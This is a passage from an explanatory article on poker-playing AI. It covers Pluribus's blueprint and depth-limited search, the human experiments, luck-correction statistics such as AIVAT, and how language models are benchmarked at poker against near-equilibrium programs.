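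After 200 minutes, Pluribus also began to skip actions with extremely negative regret in 95% of training rounds. As in Libratus, this shortcut also improves the strategies that grouped hands share. The gain is larger at a six-player table, where good players fold most hands immediately. In the second betting round, each strategy in the blueprint covers an average of 6,434 different situations.

The blueprint includes between 1 and 14 raise sizes at each decision. Brown and Sandholm chose them by hand, based on the sizes that earlier versions of Pluribus tended to use. The first betting round has the most detail because Pluribus usually plays it directly from the blueprint. For the first raise in the third or fourth round, the blueprint has at most three sizes: half the pot, the whole pot and all-in. It also sorts cards into only 200 groups in each round after the first, whereas Libratus had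 1.25 million groups in the last round alone.

Brown wrote that the coarse blueprint did not need to be excellent because the search during play was "picking up so much of the slack." gwern collected his comments in *Pluribus*, an online discussion thread.

### Why ordinary lookahead fails

A chess program searches a limited number of moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best one. This works because a chess position's value doesn't depend on how the players got there. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why the method fails when moves are hidden.

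Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, player 1 chooses first in secret and player 2 then chooses. Player 1 searches one move ahead, assuming that player 2 will follow the equilibrium strategy of picking each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then each earn zero on average, so the search rates playing rock every time as no worse than any other strategy, even though player 2 could switch to paper and win every round.

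The value of "player 1 has chosen rock" depends on how often player 1 chooses rock, because that determines player 2's best reply, so it is an error to treat it as a fixed number. DeepStack's solution was to use neural networks that estimate values from both players' ranges, but Brown and Sandholm thought this might not be feasible with six players. Always calculating to the end of the hand, as Libratus did when it searched, would have taken too much computation.

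### Letting players change strategy at the limit

Pluribus searches a few actions ahead, and at that limit every player still in the hand chooses a strategy for the rest of the hand. The search has to find a strategy that holds up against these choices. Brown and Sandholm had developed the idea for two-player games with Brandon Amos in *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games*. That paper uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one whenever either player has chosen scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

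An ordinary one-move search can't find these percentages, because every option again earns zero against an equilibrium opponent. Now let player 2 switch to always playing rock, always playing paper or always playing scissors. Player 2 still can't see player 1's choice, so the switch has to be the same whatever player 1 picked. Player 1's average points per round are:

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 switches to rock | Player 2 switches to paper | Player 2 switches to scissors | Worst case |
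|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Each a third of the time | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 40% rock, 40% paper, 20% scissors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search that maximizes the worst case now finds the equilibrium. The result depends on giving player 2 the right options. If player 2 could only play the equilibrium strategy or switch to paper, always playing scissors would look safe for player 1, even though an opponent who played rock would win two points every round.

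For two-player zero-sum games, Brown, Sandholm and Amos proved that with enough strategies to choose from at the limit, any solution of the shortened game is part of a Nash equilibrium of the full one. In poker, "enough" would be an impossibly large number. Pluribus offers each player four: the blueprint, and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. (Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives the number as five, but the scientific paper and its supplement both say four.)

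To make the folding version, Pluribus multiplies every folding probability by five and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the folding version folds about 56%, calls 33% and raises 11%. A player chooses separately among the four options in each situation it can distinguish at the search limit, so 100 such situations give more than 10⁶⁰ combinations.

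The earlier two-player program let only the opponent choose at the limit. This gave the opponent an unrealistic advantage, so the program played too defensively. In Pluribus, the searching player gets the same four options as its opponents. The method has no proof for games with more than two players, so the evidence for it at a six-player table is how well Pluribus played.

### Searching during a hand

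Pluribus searches in every betting round after the first. It searches in the first round only if an opponent's raise differs by more than 100 dollars from every size in the blueprint and no more than four players remain. Otherwise it rounds the raise to a nearby size.

In the first round, Pluribus searches to the end of that round. In the second round, if more than two players remain, it searches to the start of the third round or until the second raise, whichever comes first. In all other cases it searches to the end of the hand. When an opponent bets an amount that the search didn't include, Pluribus adds that exact amount and searches again.

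In each search, Pluribus works out how it would play every hand it could be holding, then acts with its real cards. This keeps its strategy balanced across its whole range.

Pluribus estimates its opponents' ranges by assuming that they have been playing its own strategy. This is the unsafe subgame solving described in the previous section, which can give very bad results when an opponent has played differently. Brown and Sandholm accepted the risk because unsafe solving is about four times as fast and usually does better in matches. They reduced the risk by starting each search from the beginning of the current betting round, so that the solution allows for opponents who have already departed from the expected strategy in that round.

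### The computing cost

Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. Brown and Sandholm estimated the cost at about $144 at the cloud rates of the time. The Libratus blueprint took 6 million core hours, almost 500 times as much, for a game with a third as many players. During play, Pluribus ran on one 28-core machine with 128 gigabytes of memory and no graphics cards. Libratus used 1,400 cores, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Each Pluribus search took between 1 and 33 seconds. When Pluribus played against copies of itself, a hand took 20 seconds on average, about half as long as professionals usually need.

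Pluribus needed less computing power and memory mainly because it searched only part of the way to the end of the game. Brown and Sandholm estimate that this reduced both requirements by a factor of at least 100,000. Poker results are so noisy that they lacked the resources to measure how much each improvement added to Pluribus's playing strength.

### One professional against five copies

In one experiment, a single professional played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series of Poker main event in 2000, each played 5,000 hands this way. They played from home on their own schedules, with no time limit. Each received $2,000 for taking part, with another $2,000 for whoever did better. Neither knew the other's identity or results.

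The five copies of Pluribus could not deliberately work together against the human, because Pluribus does not know who its opponents are and does not adapt to them.

Brown and Sandholm removed much of the effect of good or bad cards by replaying each hand with another copy of Pluribus, the Control, in the human's seat and subtracting the Control's result from the human's. Six identical players break even on average, so the subtraction favours neither side. If the human and the Control both folded in the first betting round after identical betting, the hand counted as zero.

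The design therefore tests whether anyone can do better than Pluribus in a seat surrounded by copies of Pluribus. If Pluribus's strategy were an equilibrium, nobody could. Either of the two professionals could have refuted this by winning, but two players are far too few to establish it.

Together they lost 32.7 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 14.9 and a p-value of 0.014:

| Player | Loss (mbb/hand) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
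|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Elias | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
| Both | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |

Ferguson's result is not statistically significant on its own. Brown and Sandholm suggest that he may have lost less because of luck, skill or his cautious tendency to fold in difficult and unfamiliar situations.

A third professional, Linus Loeliger, played his 5,000 hands after Brown and Sandholm had submitted the final version of their paper. Facebook AI (2019), the research group where Brown then worked, notes that many consider Loeliger the best in the world at six-player no-limit cash games. Including him lowers the average loss to 23 mbb/hand. He lost only 5 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 10, which is indistinguishable from breaking even, so the evidence that Pluribus beats him is weaker than the evidence that it beats other good professionals.

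### Five professionals and one copy

In the other experiment, one copy of Pluribus played against five humans at a time. Thirteen professionals took part, each with career winnings of at least a million dollars. They included Jason Les and Jimmy Chou, who had lost to Libratus in 2017. Each day, five of the available professionals played, and the group completed 10,000 hands in 12 days. Five of the thirteen filled 70% of the human seats.

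Each professional kept the same alias throughout, so the others could learn how an opponent played without knowing who it was. But they knew which player was Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm asked the professionals not to collude or use software to help make decisions.

The professionals shared 50,000 dollars, an average of one dollar per player per hand. The pay for each hand was 1 + 0.005X dollars, where X was the player's win rate in mbb/hand after a correction for luck, limited to between −120 and 120. Pay ranged from 0.40 to 1.60 dollars a hand. A player who did 100 mbb/hand better earned 50 cents more per hand, or about 90 dollars more per hour at the usual pace of 180 hands. The correction was modest, so luck still had a large effect on each player's pay. The players did not learn their corrected scores until the experiment ended.

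Pluribus won 47.7 mbb/hand after AIVAT was used to reduce the effect of luck. The standard error was 25.0 and the one-tailed p-value 0.028. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate for six-player poker, especially against professionals.

The humans played 13 more hands than planned, which the analysis left out. Including them would have raised the result to 50.9 mbb/hand. Those 13 hands added about 33 big blinds to Pluribus's corrected winnings, which gives an idea of how volatile the game is even after correction. They probably also explain why Facebook AI reports a p-value of 0.021 instead of 0.028, since a win rate of 50.9 mbb/hand with the same standard error gives 0.021.

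### How strong the statistics are

Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which check only whether Pluribus was profitable. That is reasonable for an experiment meant to show that a program wins, but it halves the p-value. A two-tailed test gives 0.028 for the experiment with one human and 0.056 for the one with five. The second figure is above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the 95% confidence interval for Pluribus's win rate with five humans runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/hand.

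Neither experiment is conclusive alone, but combining them with equal weight gives a two-tailed p-value of about 0.004. Including Loeliger's hands hardly changes this, because his small loss lowers Pluribus's average win rate while the extra hands make it more precise. Like the Libratus analysis, the calculation treats hands as independent.

The results are too noisy to rank the professionals. The one who played most, in 9,121 of the 10,000 hands, finished 142 mbb/hand ahead after a simpler correction for luck, with a standard error of 86. Another finished 87 mbb/hand behind, with a standard error of 88. Pluribus made a profit from the table as a whole, but that doesn't imply it was better than each professional.

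### The unadjusted loss

Paterson and Sanders (2025), in *Playing the Player*, describe a poker program designed to exploit weak human players. They call the Pluribus result "contentious" because Pluribus lost chips before the correction for luck. A poster in Rhodeman77's forum thread, *AI can now beat multi player Hold'em game*, made the same objection and put the loss at seven big blinds per hundred hands.

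The published hand histories confirm the loss. Brown and Sandholm released a file of hands from the experiment with five humans. Each line records the cards and bets in one hand and the chips each player won or lost. In one hand, reproduced in the *Standalone parser for the hands that pluribus played*, a player under the alias MrBlue wins 900 chips and Pluribus folds a five and a three without losing any chips. Kim and Sandholm (2026) analysed the file in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* and found that Pluribus lost an average of 70 mbb/hand, or about 700 big blinds (seven full starting stacks) over 10,000 hands.

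The raw score has a standard error of 88 mbb/hand. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 240 to a win of about 100, and the corrected result of 48 is well inside that range. The raw score is therefore too noisy to show whether Pluribus played better or worse than the professionals. Making it as precise as the corrected score would take about 124,000 hands, or nearly 700 hours of play instead of about 56.

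Paterson and Sanders also conclude that 10,000 hands are too few to judge a player, because their own program's results varied by as much as 180 mbb/hand between different stretches of that length.

They also misdescribe the correction, AIVAT, as scoring each decision by how closely it matches the play of a perfect version of Pluribus, regardless of the money won. AIVAT actually starts from the chips Pluribus won or lost and adjusts them for estimated luck. Poor estimates make the score noisier, but on average it still equals the true win rate. A program that loses to its opponents in the long run would therefore get a negative score on average, however faithfully it followed its own strategy.

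The gap between −70 and 48 is large, but luck could plausibly explain it. If the corrected score and the luck are roughly uncorrelated, the luck over 10,000 hands has a standard deviation of about 84 mbb/hand. The gap of 118 would then be 1.4 standard deviations of bad luck, and about one match in twelve would go at least that badly.

A stronger objection is that outsiders can't reproduce the corrected figure. The full correction requires the probability of each action Pluribus might have taken with each hand it might have held. The published file does not contain these probabilities, so Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the luck of the cards. Three versions of that weaker correction gave −98, −25 and −22 mbb/hand, with standard errors between 75 and 99. These estimates are too imprecise to contradict the original result.

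Kim and Sandholm also show how someone could misuse the correction. AIVAT relies on estimates of how much each situation is worth, and its guarantee holds only if the analyst fixes those estimates before seeing the results. When Kim and Sandholm instead tuned the estimates to the Pluribus hands, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other choices, they could "prove" either that any given player had won or that the same player had lost.

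They state that the 2019 results were correct and that they know of no published analysis that broke the rule. Sandholm is one of Pluribus's two creators, so this is not an independent check. The method is sound and the raw score is compatible with its result, but accepting the 47.7 figure means relying on Brown and Sandholm's own calculation.

### Looking for weaknesses

One analysis of the same hands appears to contradict the claim that Pluribus plays a fixed strategy. *Rational AI* (Haaf, Singh and colleagues, 2021) fits a model of risk-taking to each player's decisions to play or fold in the first betting round. It reports that Pluribus became more averse to risk after winning or losing a significant amount in the previous hand. But Pluribus begins each hand from the same blueprint and keeps no record of the previous result, so the shift more likely reflects chance, or differences between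 the hands that the model did not capture. The model also relied on estimates of the players' odds and payoffs, which nobody can calculate exactly.

Professionals who play an unchanging opponent have a chance to find a flaw and exploit it repeatedly. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that the humans did not find one. The evidence is modest, because 10,000 hands are barely enough to show that Pluribus won, let alone to detect a gradual decline.

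According to press coverage quoted by gwern, Elias found that an earlier version bluffed too often and had other flaws. Brown and Sandholm modified and retrained the program after suggestions from him and other players, and Elias later said "you couldn't find any holes". Human criticism therefore helped shape the final version, even though Pluribus learned without data from human games. A commenter in the same thread reports that one participant still thought Pluribus had holes and was not especially strong, but this account is second-hand and the commenter does not identify any of the holes.

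Pluribus's winning strategy included frequent donk bets, which players traditionally consider a mistake. A donk bet means calling at the end of one betting round and then betting first in the next. Pluribus did this far more often than the professionals. Like them, it generally avoided limping, which means entering a hand by just calling the big blind. It tried limping in self-play but gradually gave it up in every seat except the small blind, where half of that bet is already in the pot.

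## How can a player's strength be measured when luck hides it?

The corrected win rate that Brown and Sandholm reported for Pluribus against five professionals had a standard error of 25 mbb/hand over 10,000 hands. A standard error is the spread (standard deviation) of single results divided by the square root of the number of results. The corrected result of one hand therefore had a spread of 25 × √10,000 = 2,500 mbb, or two and a half big blinds, which is about fifty times Pluribus's measured edge.

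These figures already include AIVAT, the correction for luck. Brown and Sandholm estimate that AIVAT cuts the variance, which is the square of the spread, by a factor of about nine. Without it, the spread would be three times as large, about 7,500 mbb, and the standard error would be about 75 mbb/hand, well above the measured win of 47.7 mbb/hand. The uncorrected standard error from the actual hands was a little higher, at 88 mbb/hand.

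### How many hands a match needs

Let s be the spread of a single hand's result, d the true difference in win rate, and n the number of hands. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × s/√n on either side of the result, so it narrows to ±d after

n = (1.96 × s / d)² hands.

A match of that length is a coin flip, because the measured result falls short of d half the time and the interval then includes zero. Replacing 1.96 with 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a significant result. For a difference of 50 mbb/hand, the margin that professionals consider sizable, the formula gives:

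| Six-player games like those of Pluribus | Spread per hand (mbb) | Hands for an interval of ±50 | Hands for an 80% chance of significance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With AIVAT | 2,500 | 9,604 | 19,600 |
| Without AIVAT | 7,500 | 86,436 | 176,400 |

The professionals played 180 hands an hour when they played four tables at once. At that pace, the hands in the last column would take 109 hours to play with AIVAT and 980 without it.

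Halving the difference between two players quadruples the number of hands needed to detect it. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, point out that comparing programs therefore takes more hands as they improve, because strong programs differ less from one another. Comparing two players by their separate results against the same opponent requires twice as many hands from each player, because both results contain error.

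The spread depends on the game and the players. Heads-up matches with stacks of 200 big blinds are much noisier than Pluribus's games. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the correction, reports a 95% interval of ±220 mbb/hand for DeepStack's uncorrected win rate over 44,852 hands. That implies a spread of about 24,000 mbb, so it would take about 1.8 million hands to have an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 50 mbb/hand. AIVAT narrowed the interval to ±40, which reduces the requirement to about 59,000 hands.

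A player's style also affects how precisely its strength can be measured. Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 hands against the same program and scored the results with AIVAT. The standard error was 30 mbb/hand for GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting and 256 for GPT-4, so the estimate for GPT-5.3 was more than eight times as precise.

### Dealing the same cards twice

Duplicate dealing is a simpler remedy. Two programs play a hand, then play it again with the same cards but the seats swapped. A program that had aces against kings the first time has kings against aces the second. If both programs play the cards the same way, the two results cancel exactly.

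Softmax uses this method in OS Poker, a set of poker contests for language models. It deals two hands from each shuffled deck and moves the players half-way round the table in between. Control, the copy of Pluribus that replayed each professional's hands, served the same purpose.

The luck cancels only while the players act alike. Billings and Kan note that once their actions diverge, especially if one folds and the other continues, the rest of the hand is no longer comparable. Suppose program A folds a weak hand on the flop and loses three big blinds. Program B, with the same cards in the replay, calls a large bet, gets the one card it needs and wins 100. A finishes the two hands 103 big blinds behind B, even if B's call was a mistake.

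Replaying hands also requires players who can't remember them. Programs can start each hand with no memory of the last, but a person would recognize the cards, so matches against humans usually use two people. One plays a series of hands against the program while a partner at another table plays the same series against it, holding the cards the program held at the first table. The organizers then add the two people's results together. The University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition Results* lists human players in pairs for each match. Even with this pairing, the organizers declared a winner only if the margin was more than 25 small bets (the size of a bet in the early rounds of limit hold'em).

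### How AIVAT removes luck

An early tool from Billings and Kan's group tried to avoid the effect of luck by comparing each decision with the best action for someone who could see all the cards. By this standard, a player with the second-best possible hand on the river should fold whenever the opponent holds the best one and raise otherwise. Nobody could play that way without seeing the opponent's cards, and the tool predicted future results poorly. Its successor, DIVAT, compares both players with the same baseline betting strategy.

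AIVAT starts with the chips a player won or lost and corrects for each lucky or unlucky event along the way. It does not grade the player's decisions. For example, a program's hand might have a one-in-four chance of improving on the last card. If we assume for simplicity that the program wins 800 chips when the card helps and loses 200 when it doesn't, the situation is worth 0.25 × 800 − 0.75 × 200 = 50 chips on average.

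The analyst doesn't know these outcomes but has estimated them in advance as 600 and −100. By those estimates, the program's position before the card was worth 0.25 × 600 − 0.75 × 100 = 75. The correction is the estimated value before the event minus the estimated value after it:

| | Card helps (1 in 4) | Card misses (3 in 4) | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips won | 800 | −200 | 50 |
| Estimate | 600 | −100 | 75 |
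| Correction | −525 | 175 | 0 |
| Corrected result | 275 | −25 | 50 |

The average is still 50, although both estimates were wrong. The two possible results are now 300 chips apart instead of 1,000, so it takes about an eleventh as many hands to measure the average as precisely.

In general, let event a have probability p(a) and estimated value u(a), and let a* be the event that occurred. The correction is

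[sum of p(a) × u(a) over all events] − u(a*).

Over many hands, u(a*) averages to the sum in the brackets, so the correction averages zero whatever the estimates are. Even a mistake as bad as swapping the two estimates in the example would give corrected results of 1,325 and −375, which are further apart than the uncorrected ones but still average 50. The correction is guaranteed to average zero only if the probabilities are exact and the analyst fixed the estimates before seeing the results.

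Cards satisfy the first requirement because everyone knows the odds of the deal. So do the actions of a program that records its probabilities. If the program bluffs one time in four, its choice is a draw with known odds, and the table above would work equally well with "bluffs" and "checks" at the top. Earlier methods could correct for the cards but not for most of a player's random choices, which add a lot of noise because good poker players have to randomize. AIVAT cannot correct for a human's decisions, because people do not supply probabilities for their actions.

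The method's other component deals with the program's private cards. The opponent can't see them, so would have acted the same way whichever hand the program held. AIVAT can therefore replace the program's actual hand with its whole range. In the bluffing game from the first section, the equilibrium bettor bets every unbeatable hand and half of the worthless ones. After a bet and a call, the bettor wins 200 chips with probability 2/3 and loses 100 with probability 1/3. AIVAT scores the hand as the average, a win of 100 chips, whichever hand the bettor actually held.

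To calculate these weights, the analyst has to know how often the program would have bet with hands it did not hold, so AIVAT needs one player's full strategy. The corrections also use the range, because each estimated value is an average over the hands the program could have held at that point.

AIVAT needs only one player's strategy in a heads-up match, because the opponent's score is the program's score with the sign reversed. Provost and colleagues know their own program's strategy, so they can score any language model from its actions alone. AIVAT is less useful for judging individuals at a six-player table. Brown and Sandholm could not meaningfully apply it to each professional, because Pluribus played little part in most of the hands that any one human played.

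How much luck AIVAT removes depends on how good its estimates are. Burch and colleagues tested it in Leduc poker, the six-card miniature game, where they could compute excellent estimates. When an equilibrium strategy played against itself, AIVAT with one player's strategy reduced the spread by 99.8%, compared with 45% for the best earlier combination of methods. When the opponent called or raised at random, the same estimates fitted less well and the reduction fell to 75%.

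In heads-up no-limit hold'em, estimates from a very coarse version of the game reduced the spread by about 68%. For the DeepStack match, Burch and colleagues report an 85% reduction, which they say made each hand as informative as 44 uncorrected ones. Their overall intervals narrowed from ±220 to ±40, which implies a somewhat smaller gain, equivalent to about 30 hands rather than 44.

Correcting for luck with AIVAT can reverse an individual player's apparent result. Martin Sturc finished 515 ± 575 mbb/hand ahead of DeepStack in chips (95% interval), but 70 ± 119 behind after the correction, so the match doesn't establish which of the two was better. Dmitry Lesnoy finished 87 ahead in chips, but the correction changes this to a clear loss of 411 ± 138.

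Burch and colleagues also applied AIVAT to 28 matches in which DeepStack and a human played until one of them ran out of chips. Each side won 14. The researchers used each player's share of the chips as an estimate of the chance of winning. The corrected estimate of DeepStack's chance of winning a match was 59%, with a 95% interval of ±1.8 percentage points.

### A fixed opponent

Removing luck makes a win rate precise, but the win rate still depends on the opponent. A near-equilibrium program is a useful opponent because an entrant that breaks even against it makes almost no EV mistakes. Researchers can compare two models that never play each other by how much each loses to the program, even if the models were released years apart, provided the program stays the same. Provost and colleagues plan to keep improving their program, so exact comparisons over time would require them to keep the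 old version available too.

Because the program does not adapt, it leaves frequency mistakes unpunished, and other tests have to look for them.

### Looking for the worst case

In a small enough game, a tester can calculate exploitability exactly. Kuhn poker has three cards, one betting round and 12 decision points. Leduc is larger, with two rounds, but a computer can still find a best response immediately. Softmax's OS Poker measures each entrant's exploitability in both games and also runs contests in heads-up and six-player hold'em. Each entrant is a set of written instructions given to the language model Claude, along with the cards and the state of the table.

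It is easy to ask a language model for its action at all 12 decision points in Kuhn poker, but harder to estimate its probabilities, because a tester who sees only the replies has to ask each question many times. Errors in those estimates make the model look more exploitable than it is, since the calculated best response takes advantage of chance patterns in the replies. In matching pennies, for example, a perfect player who chooses each side half the time will rarely split exactly 50–50 in 100 replies. A best response to the observed frequencies would appear to win about 8% of the stake per round on average, although the player has no weakness.

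A good result in a small game also may not carry over to a large one. Kuhn poker has a published solution that a language model might have memorized, and it doesn't involve long sequences of bets, choosing bet sizes or grouping similar hands. Playing it well shows that a model can randomize properly in a simple situation, but a bad result is more informative, because a model that can't balance its bluffs with three cards is unlikely to manage it with a full deck.

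For full no-limit hold'em, testers can fall back on local best response, the lower bound on exploitability from the first section. It values each action as if nobody would bet again. Suppose there are P chips in the pot, and local best response considers betting b. If the program would fold with a fraction f of its range, and local best response would win a fraction w of the time after a call, the bet is worth

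f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + b) − (1 − w) × b].

If a hand has no chance of winning, w is zero, and a bet of 200 into a pot of 100 breaks even when the program folds two-thirds of its range. If the program folds 80%, the bet earns 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 chips, so local best response will always make it.

This procedure won up to 4,020 mbb/hand from the 2016 version of Slumbot. Slumbot relied on an abstraction, so an opponent with full access to its strategy could keep steering it into situations it misplayed. Provost and colleagues also see Slumbot's limited set of bets as a source of potential weaknesses.

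Ordinary opponents, even excellent ones, exploit only a small part of this weakness. In 2022, Provost and colleagues' near-equilibrium program beat a later version of Slumbot, the 2018 competition champion, by 194 ± 41 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands. That margin is very large by professional standards, but only about a twentieth of what local best response won from the 2016 version. The two versions may differ in strength, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

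Applying local best response to a language model would take a lot of work. On the flop, the tester can see the two cards held by the model's opponent and the three on the table, which leaves 1,081 possible hands for the model. To find f, the tester would have to ask the model several times what it does with each hand, for every bet size under consideration. Grouping equivalent suits would reduce the work, but each later decision would need new queries.

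### Agreement with a solver

It takes far fewer resources to ask a model for one action in each of many prepared situations and check its answers against a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies. PokerBench does this with 11,000 situations.

It is hard to decide which answers to count as correct. Billings and Kan emphasize that a poker situation generally has no single best action, and that very different strategies can be equally good. Suppose the solver bets 60% of the time and checks 40%. If only the more frequent action counts as correct, a model that always bets gets full marks, while the solver would be marked wrong 40% of the time. If both actions count, the model and the solver both get full marks, so the test doesn't detect mistakes in how often a player chooses each action.

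Simple agreement also gives every error the same weight. Folding a very strong hand to a bet in a huge pot loses far more chips than a slightly loose call before the flop, but each counts as one wrong answer. A model could therefore improve its score while losing more chips. Recording how much expected value each answer loses would fix this, but it would still not detect frequency mistakes.

### Ratings among the entrants

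Many public contests rank language models only by their results against each other, without a fixed opponent. Kaggle Game Arena, a series of game contests from Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle, took this approach when it added poker in 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes the format as heads-up no-limit hold'em. The top eight models on the poker leaderboard entered a tournament that began on 2 February, with semi-finals the next day and a final on 4 February, when the organizers were due to release the full leaderboard.

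A tournament like this can identify the best of eight players, subject to luck, but it can't establish how good any of them is. It would produce a champion whether all eight would almost break even against a near-equilibrium program or lose more to it than someone who folds every hand would.

The same limitation applies to numerical ratings. In the Elo system, which comes from chess and which Softmax uses for its poker ladder, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

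1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The formula uses only the difference D, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. The ratings therefore measure strength only relative to the other entrants. If all the entrants improved equally, their ratings would not change. A model's rating can also move while it plays the same way, because the field has changed. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google committed to continuously adding new models to Game Arena.

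Vals AI's *Poker Agent* reports a contest in which 17 models played 20,000 hands of no-limit hold'em at a ten-seat table. GPT 5.2 came first with a rating of 1131.8, but the rating only measures its strength relative to the other 16 models. It can't be converted into mbb/hand against an equilibrium player or any other measure of skill outside the group.

A permanent entrant of known strength would give the ratings the fixed reference point they lack. Softmax has two scripted players that could fill this role. One plays an exact equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker and follows simpler rules in the larger games. The other is predictable and deliberately exploitable. Ratings relative to the first would have a clear meaning in Kuhn poker but a much less clear one in hold'em, where its rules only roughly approximate good play.

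Luck is an additional problem in small contests. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* describes a five-day event in which nine language models played 3,799 hands. If the hands were as variable as the uncorrected ones in Pluribus's games, each model's win rate had a standard error of about 140 mbb/hand. The real figure was probably higher, because the models began with 5,000 big blinds, 50 times as many as Pluribus's opponents, and could win or lose far more in a single hand. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes o3's victory to "playing the most consistent game", but 3,799 hands are too few to rule out that o3 won because it had better cards.

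Even with unlimited hands, the ranking can depend on the scoring rule. The Annual Computer Poker Competition used two rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*. One ranked programs by total winnings, and the other repeatedly eliminated the program with the worst results until one remained.

Ranking by total winnings and ranking by elimination can produce different winners. Suppose program A beats B by 10 mbb/hand and C by 50, while B beats C by 200. B has the highest total, 190 to A's 60, because it takes more from a weak opponent. Under elimination, C goes out first and A then beats B, so the program that is harder to beat wins.

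### Winning from weak players

Taking chips from weak players is a separate skill from avoiding losses to strong ones. In Billings and Kan's examples, a player should call more often with mediocre hands against someone who bluffs too much, and fold more of them against someone who seldom bluffs. An equilibrium strategy makes neither adjustment. Matches against a near-equilibrium program can't measure how well a player exploits weak opponents, because the program has almost no weaknesses to exploit.

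Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a program specifically for it. They started with AlphaHoldem, which learns through self-play and treats each hand separately, and added a neural network that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In training, the program played against current and older versions of itself and against hand-written opponents with typical human flaws, such as betting too much or too little.

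They then tested it in Kuhn and Leduc poker. Against the flawed opponents in Leduc, it won about 1,000 mbb/hand, while a version trained only by self-play, in the style of AlphaHoldem, won 500. In Kuhn, the figures were about 380 and 30. It also did better than the self-play version against flawed Leduc opponents that it had not met in training.

Some of that advantage could come from training against weak players rather than from reading their past hands. To separate the two, Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands from the trained program, and its winnings fell by about half. This is good evidence that the program adapts to its opponent, although part of the drop may have come from removing an input the network had learned to depend on.

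The program gained this ability without doing worse against equilibrium opponents, but that result can't rule out frequency mistakes. The flawed opponents in these tests followed fixed strategies, so they never took advantage of the changes in the program's play, though a human professional might.

Winnings from weak players also need to be scaled, because some weak players can be beaten for much more than others. Murgoci and colleagues found that in Kuhn poker, average winnings from unfamiliar opponents hardly seemed to rise during training. When they divided the winnings from each opponent by what a best response would have won, they saw steady improvement. The program had been learning to beat opponents whose mistakes were worth very few chips, so those gains barely changed the average number of chips won.

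## How much do language models lose to a near-equilibrium program?

The best language models lost between 132 and 223 mbb/hand to a near-equilibrium program in two sets of tests from spring 2026. The first was by Provost and colleagues in March, and the second was by Li, Wang and Huang, in *PokerSkill*, in May. The models played heads-up no-limit hold'em unaided, choosing each action from a text description of the hand, without tools, added strategy advice or poker-specific training. GPT-4, released three years earlier, lost 1,362 mbb/hand.

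The opponent was GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program. Researchers do not test language models against Libratus or Pluribus, because neither has a public version. Zhao, Yan and colleagues reported in *AlphaHoldem* (2022) that almost none of the leading heads-up programs were available to outsiders. Slumbot was the only one they knew of that other programs could play online.

### From Libratus to GTO Wizard AI

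Slumbot, written by Eric Jackson, won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018, and Jackson opened it to outside programs in 2021. Slumbot computes its whole strategy in advance and looks up each action in a table. Several later programs have played it, so match results allow a rough, indirect comparison between Libratus and GTO Wizard AI.

The chain of comparisons starts with Libratus, which beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/hand. Brown and Sandholm report that Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the 2016 competition by 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20 mbb/hand. One of them was an earlier version of Slumbot.

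Later programs played Slumbot directly. Noam Brown and three colleagues built ReBeL, which learns by self-play and searches during each hand. Their paper, *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), also lists a result for Modicum, the program that Brown, Sandholm and Amos had run on a four-core processor. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020), Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues rebuilt DeepStack from its published description, then created Supremus by adding more training data, more bet sizes and a faster solver. Zhao and colleagues made their own copy of DeepStack, as well as AlphaHoldem, which picks each action in about three milliseconds without searching.

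| Program | Margin over Slumbot (mbb/hand) | 95% interval | Hands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baby Tartanian8 (2016 Slumbot) | 12 or 24 | ±10 or ±20 | not given |
| Modicum | 11 | ±10 | not given |
| ReBeL | 45 | ±10 | not given |
| DeepStack, rebuilt by Zarick and colleagues | −63 | ±78 | 150,000 |
| Supremus | 176 | ±86 | 150,000 |
| DeepStack, rebuilt by Zhao and colleagues | 103 | not given | 100,000 |
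| AlphaHoldem | 112 | ±16 | 100,000 |
| GTO Wizard AI | 194 | ±80 | 150,000 |

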